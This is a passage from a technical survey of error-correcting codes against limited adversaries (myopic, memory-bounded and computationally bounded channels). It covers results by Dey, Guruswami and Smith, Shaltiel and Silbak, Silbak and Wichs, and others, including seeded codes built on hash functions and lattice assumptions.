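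Dey and colleagues also study an adversary that sees some bits clearly and others not at all. If the visible bits are a random selection, the adversary is no better off than a blind one as long as their share is below 1 - H(p), which is about 53 percent at p = 0.1. If the adversary can choose which bits to read, and reads a share v of them, they show that a rate of 1 - v - H(p) is still possible and that the message stays secret. For v = 0.2 and p = 0.1, this rate is 0.331.

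### Beyond the threshold

If q is less than p, deterministic codes can do no better than against an omniscient adversary. The adversary has enough budget to imitate random flips with probability q, so any reliable code must let the receiver decode a codeword with that much noise. The adversary sees the codeword with the same amount of noise, so it can run the receiver's decoder and recover the whole codeword.

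This proof does not cover stochastic codes. With these codes, the adversary can still find the message but perhaps not the sender's random bits, so it may not know the rest of the codeword. Dey and colleagues left open whether this allows higher rates for bit flips. The random bits do not help if the adversary sees everything. If a message has any positive probability of being decoded correctly under the worst attack, at least one of its codewords must be decoded correctly under every attack, and the sender could use that codeword every time.

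For erasures, Sarwate reports a partial answer. Let q be the fraction of bits the adversary cannot see. If q is greater than p, the capacity is again 1 - p. If q is smaller, the adversary can erase all the bits it cannot see and use its remaining (p - q)n erasures on the other (1 - q)n bits, where it is omniscient. It can force the rate to zero if it can erase more than half of those bits, which happens when q is less than 2p - 1.

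Between these two limits, at error fractions above 1/2, only stochastic codes have a positive rate. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, for example, the adversary can erase the 40 percent it cannot see and a third of the rest. Deterministic codes then have zero capacity, and stochastic codes have a positive capacity of at most about 0.11. Against a blind adversary, the capacity would be 0.4.

The rule that a sufficiently myopic adversary can do no more harm than a blind one also has exceptions. *Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2018) studies real-valued signals, such as radio waves, where the sender and the adversary each have limited power. Even a very noisy view helps the adversary in this setting, because it can transmit a scaled-down negative copy of what it saw, which cancels part of the signal.

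If the adversary has a quarter of the sender's power and the noise in its view is ten times as strong as the signal, the attack limits the sender to 1.03 bits per symbol, compared with 1.16 against a blind adversary. The bound holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret, because the adversary can cancel part of the signal without knowing the code.

### Limits on when the adversary can spend its budget

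The push attack requires the adversary to save its budget for the end. The sliding-window constraint described earlier prevents this, and against an oblivious adversary it lets the sender transmit a short key safely. Dey and colleagues' paper on sliding windows adds that this can work even where the sender's own limits would otherwise make communication impossible.

In the earlier example, the sender may use at most 20 percent ones and the adversary may flip 25 percent of the bits. The capacity without shared randomness is zero because the adversary can copy any codeword as its error pattern. Now suppose both limits apply to stretches of the codeword, and the sender's stretches are twice as long as the adversary's. To transmit the key, the sender can put 40 percent ones into half of each stretch and only zeros into the other half. The adversary cannot copy a pattern with 40 percent ones,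 because it may flip only 25 percent of the bits there. The receiver can therefore recover the key, and the capacity rises from zero to 0.123, the same as with shared randomness.

Dey and colleagues prove this only for oblivious adversaries, and the exact condition for a positive rate remains open. For a causal adversary, a sliding window would stop the usual form of the push attack, because the push flips about a quarter of the bits in the last part of the codeword and a local budget below 1/4 does not allow that. This does not rule out other attacks, and Sarwate lists local constraints, along with adversaries that are both causal and myopic, among the models that still need study.

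## Computationally bounded channels with secret keys or stronger codes

Causal and myopic adversaries do less damage than an omniscient one because they see less. A computationally bounded channel may see the whole codeword before it changes anything, but it must choose its errors, at most pn flips, with limited computing power.

Two limits on the channel's computation are common. Cryptographers usually allow any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time is at most some power of n, however large. Most codes without a key are instead designed for a channel that is a circuit with at most n^c logic gates, where the designer fixes c in advance. A circuit can have facts about the code built into it, including a harmful error pattern that took years to find.

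Limiting the channel's computing power does not help a deterministic code without a key. Shaltiel and Silbak (2016), in *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, point out that if some error pattern defeats the decoder on some message, a trivial circuit can contain that pattern and add it to the codeword. The sender therefore needs random bits that nobody could have built into the channel, either shared in a key or drawn afresh for each codeword.

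### A short seed instead of a long key

Most of these codes rely on pseudorandom generators. A generator G stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. More precisely, G fools circuits of size T with error ε if every circuit A with at most T gates and a one-bit output satisfies

|Pr[A(G(seed)) = 1] - Pr[A(random string) = 1]| ≤ ε

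The output is far from truly random. A 100-bit seed can produce at most 2^100 different strings, and an adversary with unlimited computing power could check whether a given string is one of them.

Cryptographic generators are built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, then generators that fool every polynomial-time test also exist.

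Lipton used such a generator to shorten the key for scrambling. The sender and receiver share only a seed, and each of them expands it into the permutation and the offset. To see why this is safe, suppose some channel defeats the seeded code more often than it defeats scrambling with a truly random key. One could then build the following test for strings as long as the full key:

1. Use the string as the permutation and offset, and encode a message m.
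2. Run the channel on the codeword.
3. Undo the scrambling, decode, and output 1 if the result is not m.

The probability that the test outputs 1 is the failure probability of ordinary scrambling when the input is truly random, and that of the seeded code when the input comes from the generator. These two probabilities differ by at most ε, because otherwise the test would distinguish the generator's output from random bits. If scrambling fails once in a million transmissions and ε is one in a million, the seeded code fails at most twice in a million. The test runs the encoder, the channel, and the decoder, so the generator must fool circuits large enough to run all three.

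The required seed length depends on the kind of limit placed on the channel. A channel of size n^c can store the generator's output for roughly n^(c - 1) seeds. If the sender uses one of these seeds, a channel that knows the message can recognize the transmitted word and look up the permutation. The seed must therefore be longer than about (c - 1) log₂ n bits.

A seed of about 3c log₂ n bits is enough to select a string from a table that fools circuits of size T = n^c. There are only about 2^(T log T) such circuits, and a table of slightly more than T³ random strings almost certainly fools all of them with error 1/T. For c = 2 and a million-bit codeword, the seed is about 120 bits, instead of the 19.5 million needed for a random permutation and offset. *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022) uses a version of Lipton's code whose seed length is proportional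 to log n in this way.

Such a seed does not protect against every polynomial-time channel, because a channel whose running time has a larger exponent could try all the seeds. If one-way functions exist, as is usually assumed, a seed of n^δ bits is enough for any fixed δ above 0. With δ = 1/2, the seed for the million-bit codeword is 1,000 bits long. Practical ciphers use keys of 256 bits or fewer, but they rely on the stronger assumption that no attack is much faster than trying every key.

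### Signing the message

Lipton's argument uses the channel's computational limit only to shorten the shared secret, so the sender and receiver still need one. In 2005 Micali and colleagues removed this need by giving the sender a secret signing key and making the matching verification key public. The receiver then has no information that is unavailable to the channel.

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of the signing key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. The scheme needs signatures that no one can forge, even after obtaining valid signatures on many messages they chose. Such signatures exist if one-way functions exist.

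To send a message m, the sender appends the value t of a counter, signs m and t together, and encodes m, t and the signature as one string with a list-decodable code. The sender then raises the counter by one. The receiver list-decodes, discards every candidate with an invalid signature, and accepts the remaining candidate with the highest counter value. In the proof, the counter and signature each take up √k symbols of a k-symbol string, so together they use 2,000 bits of a million-bit string.

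This is sieving with a signature in place of the secret tag. If the channel makes at most pn errors, the true message is on the list. The receiver then decodes incorrectly only if another candidate has a valid signature and either a higher counter or the same counter with a different message. The sender has never signed such a message and counter, so the channel has forged the signature. Anyone with a channel that often causes wrong decoding could use it to forge signatures.

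With signatures, binary codes can tolerate any error fraction below 1/2. Unique decoding is otherwise limited to 1/4 because the channel can push a codeword halfway towards another valid one. A computationally bounded channel cannot sign an alternative message itself, and one prepared in advance is useless if the sender draws the key later, so only the list-decoding limit of 1/2 remains.

Over larger alphabets, Reed-Solomon codes of rate R allow efficient list decoding up to an error fraction of 1 - √R. At R = 0.04, this is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for unique decoding.

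The rates for binary codes were low, however, because the scheme inherits the rate of its list-decodable code. The best efficient code that Micali and colleagues cite for an error fraction of 1/2 - γ has a rate proportional to γ⁴, whereas the capacity is proportional to γ².

The counter prevents the channel from exploiting old codewords it has seen, which carry valid signatures. Suppose the sender transmits x and later x′, and the two differ in fewer than n/2 positions. The channel delivers x unchanged but replaces x′ with a word halfway between them, which takes about n/4 flips. Without a counter, the receiver may find both messages on the list with valid signatures and be unable to tell which is current. A timestamp would work as well as a counter, and the receiver needs to remember earlier messages only if the channel can also drop or reorder them.

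Micali and colleagues proved that error fractions above 1/4 require all three features of their model. If neither party keeps any state, the replay attack works. If the sender has no secret, the channel can run the encoder and produce alternative codewords. If the channel has unlimited computing power and the receiver has no secret or memory, the channel can search for a word that the receiver will decode incorrectly. The first two attacks are guaranteed to succeed only with probabilities of order 1/n² and 1/n, respectively, so they rule out cryptographic reliability but not a code that usually works.

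### Codes that out-compute the channel

Without a key, the sender can still draw private random bits, but a public decoder must recover the message. A channel with enough computing time could run that decoder and recover whatever the receiver recovers. Guruswami and Smith prevent this by giving the receiver more computing time than the channel.

For every p below 1/2, every ε above 0 and every c, their theorem gives a stochastic code of rate at least 1 - H(p) - ε that works against all channels of size proportional to N^c, where N is the codeword length. The receiver returns a list of length at most polynomial in 1/ε that contains the true message with high probability. Encoding and decoding take time N^(O(c)), a polynomial with a larger exponent than the channel's. The construction also needs a long random string, drawn once and published. There is a small chance that this string is bad,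 and no efficient way to check it is known.

The code uses the control and payload blocks of the construction for oblivious errors, with two changes. The payload's offset comes from a pseudorandom generator whose output the channel cannot distinguish from random. The sender now forms each control block by adding an ordinary codeword to a randomly chosen entry from a public table of random strings. The table is large enough that the blocks look random to the channel, but the receiver can still search through it.

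The central step of the proof, the Hiding Lemma, states that the whole codeword looks like N random bits to the channel, even one that is given the message, the permutation and the positions of the control blocks. The proof replaces the control blocks with truly random strings, one at a time. A circuit that could detect any single replacement could tell that block from random bits. Once all the control blocks are random, nothing in the codeword reveals the offset's seed, so a truly random offset can replace the pseudorandom one, which makes the payload random too.

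The channel's errors therefore look as they would if it had received random bits, in which case they could not depend on the permutation or the locations of the control blocks. This resemblance is only guaranteed against small circuits, so Guruswami and Smith also have to show that a small circuit could recognize every way decoding can fail. One circuit counts the errors in each control block, and another checks whether the payload code can correct the permuted errors. If the channel caused either failure noticeably more often on real codewords than on random bits, the corresponding circuit would detect the difference. For a million-bit codeword and a channel of size T = N², the bound on the failure probability is about 2N/T, or two in a million.

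The drawback is slow decoding. In the proof, the receiver decodes each control block by trying every entry of a table with T^10 strings, where T is the number of operations the channel can perform. If T is a million, the table has 10^60 entries. The exponent is not optimized, but the table must have more entries than the channel can store.

These codes also improve the signature scheme. The scheme only requires a list that contains the true message, and these codes provide one without having to list every codeword within distance pN. With a public key, the parties therefore get unique decoding at rates up to 1 - H(p) for every p below 1/2, but the channel's exponent must now be fixed in advance.

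### From a short list to one message

Guruswami and Smith left open whether unique decoding without a key could beat the Gilbert-Varshamov rate, 1 - H(2p), for p below 1/4. Shaltiel and Silbak answered this in 2022 with codes that reach rate 1 - H(p) against channels of size n^c. These codes still use a public random string, and they fail with probability at most 1/n^c.

The receiver ends up with a list of candidate seeds because the channel can insert fake control blocks, each of which leads to a different seed. Shaltiel and Silbak eliminate the wrong candidates in two steps. First, they choose the control code so that the channel cannot turn the true seed into a related one. A small circuit can contain a few valid control blocks computed beforehand, but it cannot encode new ones. Every wrong candidate therefore almost certainly comes from a small set of seeds that depends on the channel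 and is fixed before the transmission.

The second step is to make the receiver reject any fixed wrong seed. When the receiver removes the wrong offset, the payload looks like a random string that the channel has altered in at most pn places. The receiver rejects the result unless it lies within pn flips of a codeword, so to get a wrong seed accepted, the channel would have to find a codeword within 2pn flips of a random string.

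At rates below 1 - H(2p), a random string almost never has a codeword within distance 2pn, but at higher rates it has many. For example, with p = 0.1, a rate of 0.5 and n = 1,000, a random string has about 2^217 codewords within distance 200. Shaltiel and Silbak construct payload codes for which small circuits cannot find any of these codewords. This fails for p above 1/4, because a circuit can then store a single codeword that is usually within distance 2pn of a random string.

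The capacity against these channels is thus 1 - H(p) for p below 1/4 and zero for p above 1/4. It drops from 0.189 to zero at p = 1/4, where its exact value is not fully settled. At p = 0.2 the capacity is 0.278, compared with 0.176 for a causal adversary, which sees less but has unlimited computing power. The causal adversary's babble-and-push attack requires finding another message that fits what the receiver has seen so far, and for these codes a small circuit cannot find one.

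This capacity can be reached even against circuits of exponential size, provided the exponent is small enough. Shaltiel and Silbak also prove that a random stochastic code almost certainly works against any family of at most 2^(2^(αn)) channels, for some constant α that depends on p and the gap to capacity. The exponential-size circuits form such a family. Decoding then takes exponential time as well, so the receiver still does more work than the channel.

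### Replacing the public random string

An explicit code is one that a fixed polynomial-time algorithm can encode and decode without a public random string. Constructing one that beats the omniscient limit would prove a result that complexity theorists have long sought. Shaltiel and Silbak explained the connection in 2016 with a channel that tries every error pattern within the budget and uses the first that makes decoding fail.

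The attack takes time exponential in n. If the code's rate is too high for Hamming's model, there must be a message for which the attack works on every codeword. Yet the code is supposed to withstand all circuits of size n^c, so no circuit of that size can carry out the attack. The attack is therefore a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not by circuits of size n^c. Proving that such problems exist for every c is a famous open question about circuit lower bounds.

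Shaltiel and Silbak (2023), in *Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample*, which they last revised in October 2024, gave explicit codes by assuming a lower bound of this kind. Let E be the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time 2^(O(n)) on n-bit inputs. A nondeterministic circuit receives extra input bits, called a guess, and answers yes if at least one guess makes it output 1. The assumption is:

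There is a problem in E and a constant β > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large n, no nondeterministic circuit of size 2^(βn) solves the problem on all n-bit inputs.

Under this assumption, for every p below 1/4 and every c, there are explicit codes with unique decoding against channels of size n^c, at rates as close to 1 - H(p) as desired. Complexity theorists use the assumption widely. Unlike the existence of one-way functions, it would hold even if P equalled NP. Such codes imply only a weaker lower bound, against ordinary circuits of polynomial size, and it is open whether that bound would be enough to construct them. For list decoding, Shaltiel and Silbak's 2016 codes need the exponential bound only for ordinary circuits.

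A public random string of n^d bits can serve as the table of values of a function with d log₂ n input bits, and a random function is almost certainly hard for small circuits. The assumption replaces this string by supplying a specific hard function.

The proof uses nondeterministic circuits because the channel can choose which values of the function it needs. Producing an input together with its value may be much easier than computing the value for a given input. For instance, if g is easy to compute but hard to invert, anyone can choose y first and write down (g(y), y), a correct input-output pair for the inverse of g. To exclude such shortcuts, the proof has to go from an input back to the random bits that led the channel to choose it, which it does by nondeterministic guessing.

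### Channels with little memory

For channels with limited memory, some of these results need no unproved assumption. An online channel with s bits of memory reads the codeword once and must output each bit before reading the next. In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels*, Lipton recalls that Zvi Galil, Moti Yung and Xiangdong Yu applied the seed argument to channels with memory proportional to log n. They used a generator by Noam Nisan that provably fools such channels.

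The seed in that work was still a shared secret. The table lists results without a shared secret, as Shaltiel and Silbak summarized them in 2022. In the first four rows, the rate is 1 - H(p) over the whole range of p.

| Channel's memory in bits | Decoding | Error fraction p | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | short list | below 1/2 | explicit |
| n^a for some constant a | short list | below 1/2 | explicit |
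| n^a for some constant a | unique | below 1/4 | explicit |
| slightly less than n | unique | below 1/4 | existence only |
| n (any causal adversary) | unique | rate 1 - H(p) only up to about 0.080 | existence only |

Below p = 1/4, a causal adversary therefore needs nearly n bits of memory to do its full damage, but above 1/4 the push attack needs only a small counter.

### Is natural noise computationally simple?

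Guruswami and Smith study weak channels mainly because they think the natural processes that cause errors involve little computation. Micali and colleagues go further and assume that efficient computation can reproduce every natural process. The noise models of information theory give this view some support. Shaltiel and Silbak noted in 2016 that small constant-depth circuits or online channels with logarithmic memory seem able to simulate essentially all of them. The support is limited because engineers choose models they can analyse.

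The premise that a channel is computationally bounded only requires a small circuit that produces errors with nearly the same statistics. Atmospheric noise can satisfy this because the motion of air molecules has no connection with the code, even though an exact simulation of the atmosphere around an antenna would take far more steps than any receiver could perform. A quantum system that ordinary circuits cannot imitate would be a more serious exception. The scheme would then need signatures that quantum computers cannot forge.

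If noise does not depend on the data, the oblivious model is sufficient, and its efficient codes need no assumption about computing power. The computational model is useful when noise depends on the transmitted bits, as when errors on a disk depend on neighbouring bits. Even then it is probably too pessimistic, because the proof that unique decoding fails above p = 1/4 uses a channel designed for the particular code, with one of its codewords built in, and there is no reason to expect natural noise to contain a codeword.

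A code that requires its users to out-compute the adversary protects only against deliberate attackers who have less computing power than they do. In cryptography, the honest parties usually do a little work and an attacker would have to do vastly more. The keyless codes for channels of size n^c reverse this, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker with enough computing power to run the receiver's decoder. An attacker who must act while the signal is passing has less time than a receiver who can decode later, but a few extra seconds or days are not enough for the receiver to run T^10 steps.

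The objection does not apply to some codes. In the signature scheme, the channel may have more computing power than the receiver, as long as it cannot forge signatures. Shaltiel and Silbak's 2016 paper also gives list-decodable codes for small p against circuits of constant depth and more than polynomial size. The encoder and decoder run in a fixed polynomial time, so the channel may have many more gates than the decoder takes steps. These circuits are weak in another respect, since they cannot compute whether a long string has an odd number of ones.

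For general polynomial-time channels, Shaltiel and Silbak asked as an open problem in 2022 whether cryptographic assumptions could give keyless codes that run in less time than the channel and still beat the Gilbert-Varshamov rate.

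## Codes with public randomness against any polynomial-time adversary

For binary codes with a public random seed, the answer to Shaltiel and Silbak's question is yes, at least when p is close to 1/4. Over large alphabets, where each symbol can take many values, a public seed allows nearly the best possible rates. These codes encode and decode in a fixed polynomial time but resist every polynomial-time adversary, including one that can run the decoder.

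Harmful error patterns exist for every seed, but the adversary can't start searching for them until the seed is drawn. The code is secure if that search takes too long for the adversary to finish.

### Who draws the random bits, and when

In 2020, Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*, introduced seeded codes. Silbak and Wichs (2024), in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, added self-seeded codes and compared both with randomized codes:

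- In a seeded code, the sender and receiver both use a public seed.
- A randomized code is another name for a stochastic code. Here the adversary may learn the sender's random bits from the codeword, but it must choose the message first.
- In a self-seeded code, the sender draws the random bits once and uses them for every message. The adversary knows them from the start, but the receiver needs only the received word.

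Self-seeded codes are the strongest of the three, since any self-seeded code can also serve as a seeded or a randomized one. Silbak and Wichs give the example of software makers who each pick a seed for their own encoder. Each maker's decoder can read the others' files without the makers having to coordinate.

The guarantee also depends on when the adversary chooses the message. Under selective security, it must choose the message before it sees the seed. Under adaptive security, it sees the seed first and can look for a message that the code protects badly. A storage service with a public seed needs adaptive security if strangers can upload files, because an attacker can read the seed before designing a file. Selective security is enough if the adversary has no influence on the messages.

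For a self-seeded code with random bits r, adaptive security means that every polynomial-time algorithm A satisfies

Pr[A(r) outputs m and z such that z differs from Enc(m, r) in at most pn symbols and Dec(z) ≠ m] ≤ negl(k)

where k is the message length and negl(k) stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c.

### Detecting changes with a hash

A hash function h_r uses a public seed r to turn a long message into a short string, called the hash. Two different messages with the same hash form a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more messages than hashes. The function is collision-resistant if any polynomial-time algorithm that knows r has only a negligible probability of finding a collision. For a well-designed 256-bit hash, the best general attack takes about 2^128 hash computations.

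Silbak and Wichs begin with a simple code that only detects errors. The sender cuts the message into n pieces and sends each piece together with r and the hash of the whole message:

[m₁, r, h_r(m)], [m₂, r, h_r(m)], ..., [mₙ, r, h_r(m)]

Each bracket is one symbol. The receiver checks that all symbols contain the same seed and the same hash, and that this hash matches the message. If either check fails, it reports an error.

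Suppose a million-bit message is split into 100 pieces of 10,000 bits, and each symbol contains one piece, a 256-bit seed and a 256-bit hash. Each symbol then has 10,512 bits, so the rate is 0.951. If the adversary leaves even one symbol unchanged, that symbol contains the true seed and hash, and all the other symbols must match them. A different message then passes only if its hash collides with the original's. The code therefore detects errors in up to 99 of the 100 symbols.

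The symbols in this version must grow with the length of the hash. To keep their size constant, the sender encodes the seed and hash with a separate control code and puts one symbol of the control codeword next to each piece of the message. The control code has a very low rate, so any two of its codewords differ in nearly every position. An adversary who leaves a small share of the symbols unchanged therefore cannot turn one control codeword into another, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Since the control symbols are much shorter than the pieces of the message, the overall rate remains close to 1.

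### Correcting errors with a list and a hash

To correct errors, the sender also protects the message with a code that allows efficient list decoding. The sender

1. draws r, or uses the r drawn earlier, and computes h_r(m)
2. encodes m with the list-decodable code, at a rate close to 1 - p
3. encodes the pair (r, h_r(m)) with the control code
4. joins the two codewords symbol by symbol, so that each transmitted symbol contains one symbol of each.

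The receiver splits the symbols again, list-decodes the message part, and decodes the control part to recover r and the hash. It then returns the first candidate whose hash matches.

If the adversary alters at most a fraction p of the symbols, it alters at most that fraction of each part. The true message m is therefore on the list, and for p below 1/2 the control code returns the true seed and hash. The receiver can decode incorrectly only if another candidate on the list has the same hash as m.

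By this reasoning, any successful adversary can be used to find hash collisions. Running the adversary gives a message and a corrupted codeword, and running the receiver on that codeword gives a wrong output that collides with the message. If the adversary runs in polynomial time, however large the exponent, so does the whole procedure. So if the hash is collision resistant, no polynomial-time adversary can defeat the code with more than negligible probability.

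The method is another form of sieving, but the adversary may know everything the receiver knows. Unlike the keyless codes of the previous section, this code does not need a receiver that has more computing power than the channel, because running the decoder would give the adversary only the message, the seed and the hash, which it already knows.

Randomized codes use the same construction with a weaker hash function. The message is fixed before the sender draws r, so the adversary must find a second message with the same hash rather than choose both messages. Functions that prevent this are called universal one-way hash functions, and they exist if one-way functions exist. Collision-resistant functions may need a stronger assumption, because nobody knows how to build them from one-way functions alone.

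The same decoder can correct some errors and detect many more. For any p below 1/2, Silbak and Wichs obtain codes of rate near 1 - p that correct a fraction p of errors and almost never return a wrong message as long as the adversary alters less than about a 1 - p fraction of the symbols. At p = 0.1, for example, the receiver recovers the message after errors in a tenth of the symbols. If the adversary alters 85 percent of them, the receiver may report a failure but will almost never return a wrong message.

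This works because the receiver rejects any control part that is more than pn symbols away from a valid control codeword. A false control codeword that passed this check would differ from the received word in at most 10 percent of positions, and so from the true codeword in at most 95 percent. If every two control codewords differ in 99 percent of their positions, no such false codeword exists.

### Comparison with the Singleton bound

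Over large alphabets, the Singleton bound limits the fraction of errors a code can detect or correct against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Suppose a code of length n and rate R detects any change to at most dn symbols. Any two codewords must then differ somewhere outside any given set of dn positions, since otherwise the adversary could turn one into the other by changing only those positions. The remaining (1 - d)n symbols therefore determine the message, so R is at most 1 - d. Correcting errors requires twice the distance that detecting them does, so the correctable fraction is at most (1 - R)/2. Reed-Solomon codes reach both limits.

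The table gives the error fractions that codes can approach.

| Rate | Detectable, unlimited adversary | Correctable, unlimited adversary | Detectable, polynomial-time adversary | Correctable, polynomial-time adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

For p below 1/2, a channel that randomly replaces a fraction p of the symbols from a large alphabet also has a capacity of about 1 - p, so limiting the adversary to polynomial time removes the whole loss from worst-case errors. No code can exceed the rate 1 - p, because the adversary can overwrite the first pn symbols with zeros and destroy their information. When p is at least 1/2, unique decoding is impossible without a secret such as a signing key, because the adversary can replace half of the symbols with those of another valid codeword.

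These results limit the number of symbols the adversary can alter, and the symbols can be very large. For a rate within 0.1 of 1 - p, the parameters in Silbak and Wichs's proof make each symbol more than 100 million bits long, or about 13 megabytes. Flipping one bit in every symbol then counts as altering the whole codeword. The guarantee is therefore better suited to errors that destroy large blocks at once, such as lost packets or failed disks, than to scattered bit flips.

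### Why such codes need cryptography

Silbak and Wichs also prove that, conversely, any seeded code that beats the Singleton bound yields a collision-resistant hash function, and that any randomized code that beats it yields a one-way function.

For seeded codes, the hash function is part of the codeword. Take a code of rate 0.9 that detects changes to 20 percent of the symbols, twice what the Singleton bound allows. Let h_r(m) be the first 80 percent of the codeword for m. This output is shorter than the message, so collisions exist. An adversary who found two colliding messages could send one and turn its codeword into the other's by changing only the last 20 percent, and the receiver would accept the wrong message. Since the code prevents this, finding collisions must be hard.

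The same idea covers correction, since an adversary who found two codewords at most 2pn symbols apart could send a word halfway between them.

For randomized codes, the proof needs another step because the adversary does not choose the random bits. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if one-way functions did not exist, one could take the output of any efficient function and sample an almost uniformly random input that produces it. A channel could then read the first 80 percent of a codeword, sample a message and random bits that would have produced the same symbols, and replace the rest of the codeword with the rest of the sampled message's encoding. Because the first 80 percent cannot determine the message, the sampled message is wrong at least half the time, and the receiver accepts it.

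The assumptions for large alphabets are therefore as weak as possible. An unconditional proof that such codes exist would also prove that one-way functions exist, and hence that P is not equal to NP. The converse also shows that seeded and self-seeded codes need the same assumption here, because any seeded code that beats the bound yields a collision-resistant hash, which the construction above turns into a self-seeded code.

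For error correction with binary codes, the converse is vacuous. The Singleton bound allows rates up to 1 - 2p, and the capacity, 1 - H(p), is never higher than that, so a binary code could reach capacity without beating the bound.

### The difficulty with bits

In the large-alphabet construction, altering a symbol counts as one error whether it damages the message part, the control part or both. When the symbols are bits, the adversary can choose which part to damage. The control bits are a small share of the codeword, so it can flip as many of them as it likes, as it can with the short prefix in an arbitrarily varying channel. The hash therefore has to be protected together with the message.

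Grossman and colleagues had already built binary codes in 2020. They describe their goal as pseudounique decoding, meaning wrongly decoded words may exist but no polynomial-time adversary can find one. A code has large pseudodistance, a related notion, if nobody can find two messages whose codewords are close together, even though such pairs may exist. Large pseudodistance alone does not make correction possible. If a code applies a scrambled permutation to all n-bit strings, finding two messages with close codewords may be infeasible, yet every string is a codeword, so the receiver cannot correct even one flip. Grossman and colleagues therefore start from a list-decodable code and use a hash to choose from the list.

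Unlike the signature scheme, their code needs no secret and no counter, so many devices can use it at once, as on a Wi-Fi network. However, it requires the hash function to have a strong property called two-input correlation intractability. Roughly, an adversary must be unable to find two inputs whose hashes are related in a way that would be very unlikely for random strings. Grossman and colleagues could prove this only for a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an independent random string for every new input. Such a proof rules out attacks that treat the hash function as a black box, but not attacks that exploit the inner workings of a real hash function.

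### Binary codes from lattice problems

Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, replaced this idealized function with one based on a standard assumption, learning with errors (LWE). In an LWE problem, an attacker receives many random linear equations in the same unknowns, modulo some integer, and each equation is slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations quickly if they were exact, but no efficient method is known for solving them with the errors.

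The sender encodes the message and its hash together with a linear code:

c = mB + h(m)G

B and G are public matrices of bits, and all sums are modulo 2. The receiver list-decodes the received word into pairs (m′, y′) and accepts a pair if y′ = h(m′).

A wrong pair no longer has to be a collision, because the adversary can damage the hash as well as the message. Suppose m′ is a wrong message whose pair (m′, h(m′)) is on the list. Its codeword and the true one both lie within pn flips of the received word, so they differ by some string e with at most 2pn ones. Rearranging the two encodings gives

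h(m′)G = (m + m′)B + h(m)G + e

The left side is a codeword of the code that G generates. This code has a very low rate and allows list decoding up to an error fraction of 2p, which is possible because 2p is below 1/2. Anyone who knows m, m′ and h(m) can compute the right side except for e, list-decode it, and get a short list that contains h(m′).

A wrong message m′ is therefore dangerous only if its hash is on a short list that depends on m, m′ and h(m). If the list has 1,000 entries and the hash has 256 random-looking bits, the chance that the hash of any one m′ is on the list is about 2^(-246). The proof requires a hash function for which no efficient search does noticeably better than random guessing.

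Earlier work had used LWE to construct hash functions with a similar property, but only for lists that depend on m′ alone. Here the list also depends on h(m), and so on the hash function itself. Silbak and Wichs remove this dependence by arranging many of the earlier functions in pairs. A separate short hash of the message selects one function from each pair, and h(m) consists of the outputs of the selected functions. Unless m and m′ collide under the short hash, it selects different functions for them in at least one pair. Then h(m) contains no information about the function selected only for m′, so the earlier result applies to that function.

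The argument requires the adversary to choose m before seeing the functions, so it proves only selective security. A generic conversion to adaptive security exists, but Silbak and Wichs note that it usually lowers the rate so much that the codes are no longer interesting.

The same paper achieves adaptive security with a new hash function in the style of "crypto dark matter", which mixes arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 3. The function multiplies the input by a random matrix modulo 3, which makes it longer, and then by a random matrix modulo 2, which makes it shorter. This requires assuming that polynomial-time attackers find collisions with at most exponentially small probability. The function is new, so few people have had time to test the assumption.

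*Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) then obtained adaptive security from any one of four established assumptions: LWE, decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH), quadratic residuosity (QR) or decisional composite residuosity (DCR). Under DDH, nobody who is given the a-th and b-th powers of a fixed element in a finite group can efficiently tell the ab-th power from a random one. Under QR and DCR, it is hard to recognize certain powers, such as squares, modulo a number whose prime factors are unknown.

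| Binary seeded code | When the adversary chooses the message | Assumption | Correctable error fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | after seeing the seed | correlation-intractable hash, proved only for a random oracle | up to a limit between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Silbak and Wichs | before seeing the seed | LWE | below 1/4 |
| Silbak and Wichs | after seeing the seed | crypto dark matter | up to a limit between 0.05 and 0.1 |
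| Lu and colleagues | after seeing the seed | LWE, DDH, QR or DCR | below 1/4 |

All these codes assume that the receiver knows the seed. In 2024 Silbak and Wichs listed binary self-seeded and randomized codes with the same performance as an open problem.

### What rate the binary codes reach

The 2025 codes can detect any error fraction below 1/2 at a rate near 1. Against an unlimited adversary, a binary code that detects nearly n/2 flips must have a rate near zero. The limit of 1/2 remains because the adversary can replace the codeword with the codeword of another random message, and the two differ in about half their bits. The limit for correction is 1/4 because the adversary can instead send a word halfway between the two codewords, as in the push attack.

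The rate for correction is less impressive. All the codes in the table achieve the Blokh-Zyablov bound, which is the rate of the best binary codes with the required structure and efficient list decoding. Near p = 1/4, this rate is 0.037, whereas the capacity 1 - H(p) is 0.189. This is still progress, because an unlimited adversary would force the rate to zero there. At p = 0.1 and below, however, the Blokh-Zyablov rate is lower than the Gilbert-Varshamov rate 1 - H(2p), which codes can reach even against an omniscient adversary, though without a known efficient decoder.

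The hash takes up a negligible share of the codeword, so it does not cause this gap. The LWE construction would reach 1 - H(p) with random linear codes in place of the efficient ones, but the receiver would need exponential time. Progress on binary list decoding would therefore improve the construction, provided the new codes had the nested structure that B and G require.

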